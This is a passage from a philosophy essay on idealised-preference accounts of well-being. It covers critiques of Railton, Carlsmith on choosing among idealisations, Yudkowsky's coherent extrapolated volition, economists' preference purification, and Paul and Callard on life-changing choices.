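Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned to love difficult mathematics. We can learn very little from that love about what would make the labourer's life good. Railton can answer that we should consider what the informed self wants the labourer to want, not what the informed self enjoys. But Shemmer points out that people can want things for others for selfish reasons. John may want his neighbour to want to clean the path they share, but this doesn't make cleaning it good for the neighbour.

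Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make Railton's definition of a person's good circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to want what is good for them. Without this requirement, nothing guarantees that the informed self means well. Sobel suggested that it might find our limited lives so pitiful that it wished us dead.

Shemmer proposes a weaker requirement, that the informed self should give only advice the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. He imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. This self wants the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no good reason to. Shemmer's requirement rules out such advice, but he concludes that even the best version of Railton's theory doesn't match what we ordinarily mean by a person's well-being.

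Rosati also complained that these theories identify people with their current motives, although someone may hold an ideal that conflicts with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that personal ideals are among a person's motives. If so, the informed father would consider his wish to be patient as well as his irritation, and his advice would seem less like a stranger's. We would still need to know how much weight he should give each.

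### Different ways of idealising

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds theories of this kind attractive but doubts that they give everyone a single answer. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons it can't explain to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. He has no independent standard for judging whether it has discovered something wonderful or lost touch with everything he cares about, because on these theories his values are whatever the idealised version wants.

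Less exotic cases raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. A fully informed altruist will have read it. If it converted him, he will think it opened his eyes, while his friends will think it corrupted him. The order in which he learns things may matter too, since a book that would convert him at 20 might bore him at 40.

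Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among idealisations:

- **By the facts alone.** We could give everyone full information and nothing more. But if knowing some of the facts doesn't tell people how to settle a conflict between two things they care about, knowing all of them may not either.
- **By a person's actual wishes.** Someone may wish to lose a sadistic desire to see a colleague fail, and we could imagine her without it. But both are wishes of hers, so we still need a reason to let one overrule the other. She may also disagree with herself about which person she would like to be.
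- **By the wishes she would have once idealised.** This is circular, and it is too easy to satisfy, because a brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing. The married man would likewise have been content after either pill.

Carlsmith allows that most plausible versions of a person might still agree on a good deal. Hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks, for example. Beyond that, he thinks people should treat their imagined selves as advisers and decide for themselves which to trust. He compares this to existentialism, because such a decision partly creates a person's values. But if a choice creates the standard it is judged by, it is hard to see how the choice could be wrong, and much of the reason for appealing to idealised selves was to explain such mistakes.

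### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an idealisation that a powerful AI system could act on. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him B would better serve what he wants. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should extend this reasoning to humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. One of his aims was to keep the AI's programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else.

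Yudkowsky expected some predictions to be too uncertain to act on, and some of the resulting wishes to be hard to explain to people alive now. Requiring agreement is a sensible response to Carlsmith's problem, since an AI that acts only where different idealisations agree doesn't have to choose between them. However, the idealisations may agree on very little.

The phrase about the people we wished we were gives second-order preferences a central role, and the result may depend on whether they take effect before or after we learn more. Suppose Larry wishes he weren't attracted to Ted because he believes homosexuality is wrong, a belief he would drop if he knew more. If he gains the knowledge first, he stops wishing to be rid of the attraction and keeps it. If he first becomes the person he wishes he were, he loses the attraction, and when he then learns more, he has no particular reason to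 want it back.

Yudkowsky said that people's wishes should be extrapolated in the way they would want. Larry would presumably prefer to learn the truth first, but he would see how much depended on it only if he already knew it.

### Adjusting both orders

Stanovich wants people to bring their first-order and second-order preferences into agreement, not to obey an improved self. Either preference may have to change, as in the case of John the smoker. Stanovich compares this to repairing a ship at sea, an image he takes from the philosopher Otto Neurath. The crew can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they work. Similarly, people can question any of their preferences, but only while relying on some of the others.

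This method must start with the person's real second-order preferences, which can sound like beliefs about what is good. Stanovich says a second-order preference can become a motive that competes with the first-order one, which suggests a rough test. If the smoker hides his cigarettes, or feels relieved on days when the craving is weak, he probably has the preference. If he agrees that smoking is bad but nothing else in his life reflects it, he may have only the belief. The test isn't conclusive, because a man who believes smoking is bad and fears dying will also hide his cigarettes.

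Why a smoker objects to his craving affects what his idealised self would want. If he only believes that the craving is bad, new evidence could change his mind. If he hates being ruled by it, an adviser who considered only the facts about his lungs would misunderstand him.

### Preference purification

Economists have a more practical reason to correct people's preferences. They often measure people's welfare by how far their preferences are satisfied, but experiments show that preferences can depend on irrelevant details. In one experiment, workers chose between a chocolate bar and an apple to receive at noon a week later. Their choices depended on whether researchers asked them early or late in the afternoon.

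*The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2022) describes several attempts at what economists call preference purification, which means recovering the preferences people would have without such mistakes. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest relying only on the preferences that stay the same when irrelevant conditions change. In the snack experiment, an economist using this approach would be unable to say which snack a worker preferred if the worker wanted chocolate at four o'clock and an apple at two.

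Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that purification makes sense only if each person contains a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists could then discover what the inner agent wants by correcting for the errors the shell causes. But no plausible psychological theory supports the idea of such an agent. Without an inner agent, economists who correct people's choices may just be imposing their own standards.

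The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that eating a lot of sugar is bad for it, and regrets her sugar binges. If she chooses cake over fruit, he argued, we can infer that she would choose fruit if she were rational. Infante and colleagues answered that this inference still assumes an inner rational agent.

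Beck defends Hausman by separating two ideas of rationality. People can be rational because they reasoned correctly, or because their attitudes fit together. Only the first requires a mental process that produces the right preferences. On Beck's account, the woman's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes met the requirements of rationality she accepts, so no process in her mind needs to have produced them already.

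This removes the need for an inner agent, but consistency alone is no reason to choose the fruit. The woman could also make her attitudes consistent by caring less about her health and enjoying her cake without regret. Hausman's answer seems obvious because most of us think her health matters more than the cake. Her own attitudes could also support it if she cares more about her health than about sugar even when neither is in front of her, but an economist would have to find out whether she does.

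Beck thinks purification is easier to defend if preferences are evidence of what is good for people rather than what makes it good. A passage quoted in Fumagalli's *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* gives the usual condition for treating people's preferences as reliable indicators, which is that people are good judges of what is good for them. An economist can then discount the woman's choice of cake as poor evidence. But this version gives up the idea that idealised preferences make things good, which Railton's and David Lewis's theories aimed to establish.

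### Choices that change the chooser

All these theories require someone to work out what an idealised person would want. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that people can't do this before having certain experiences. On Paul's view, nobody can know what having a child is like until they have one, and having one may also change what they care about most. As Cath explains in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, Paul concludes that people can't rationally make such a choice by predicting how the experience will feel and how much they will value it. Cath objects that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. A woman who has helped raise her younger brothers knows something about what having a child is like, and that may be enough for her to decide.

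Even perfect knowledge might not settle which life a person should choose. Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who can either teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. If she goes to Oxford, she will come to prefer that life, and Swedish dance tunes won't appeal to her. If moving to Sweden would likewise make her prefer fiddling, she will be glad of whichever choice she makes. Even if both of her possible future selves are well informed, they will give opposite advice.

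Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Wanting to discover this may be a good reason to move to Sweden, but it seems a strange reason for C. S. Lewis to keep praying, since he already had a fairly definite idea of what he hoped to become.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people in his position better. It discusses people who work towards a value they can't yet fully grasp, such as a student who takes a class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student finds the music dull and may promise herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end. She doesn't yet love music for the reasons music lovers do, and she knows her present reasons are inadequate. She wants to understand what they hear in it and expects to have a better reason for listening once she does.

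Callard thinks philosophers who write about life-changing choices pay too much attention to the moment of decision. Most people become parents, believers or music lovers gradually, and they learn what they are aiming at along the way. A student learning to love music needs a teacher, some recordings and enough patience to notice when a symphony begins to make sense, rather than an idealised self to tell her what to want.

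Her effort can still fail. After two years, she may find that she only wanted to be the sort of person who goes to concerts, or that her teacher's taste was poor. She may also learn to enjoy the music because she has told everyone that she does. Callard's account explains how someone can reasonably pursue a value before understanding it, but it doesn't guarantee that there is anything to understand. C. S. Lewis at least had occasional days when prayer was full of comfort, which gave him some evidence of what he was working towards.
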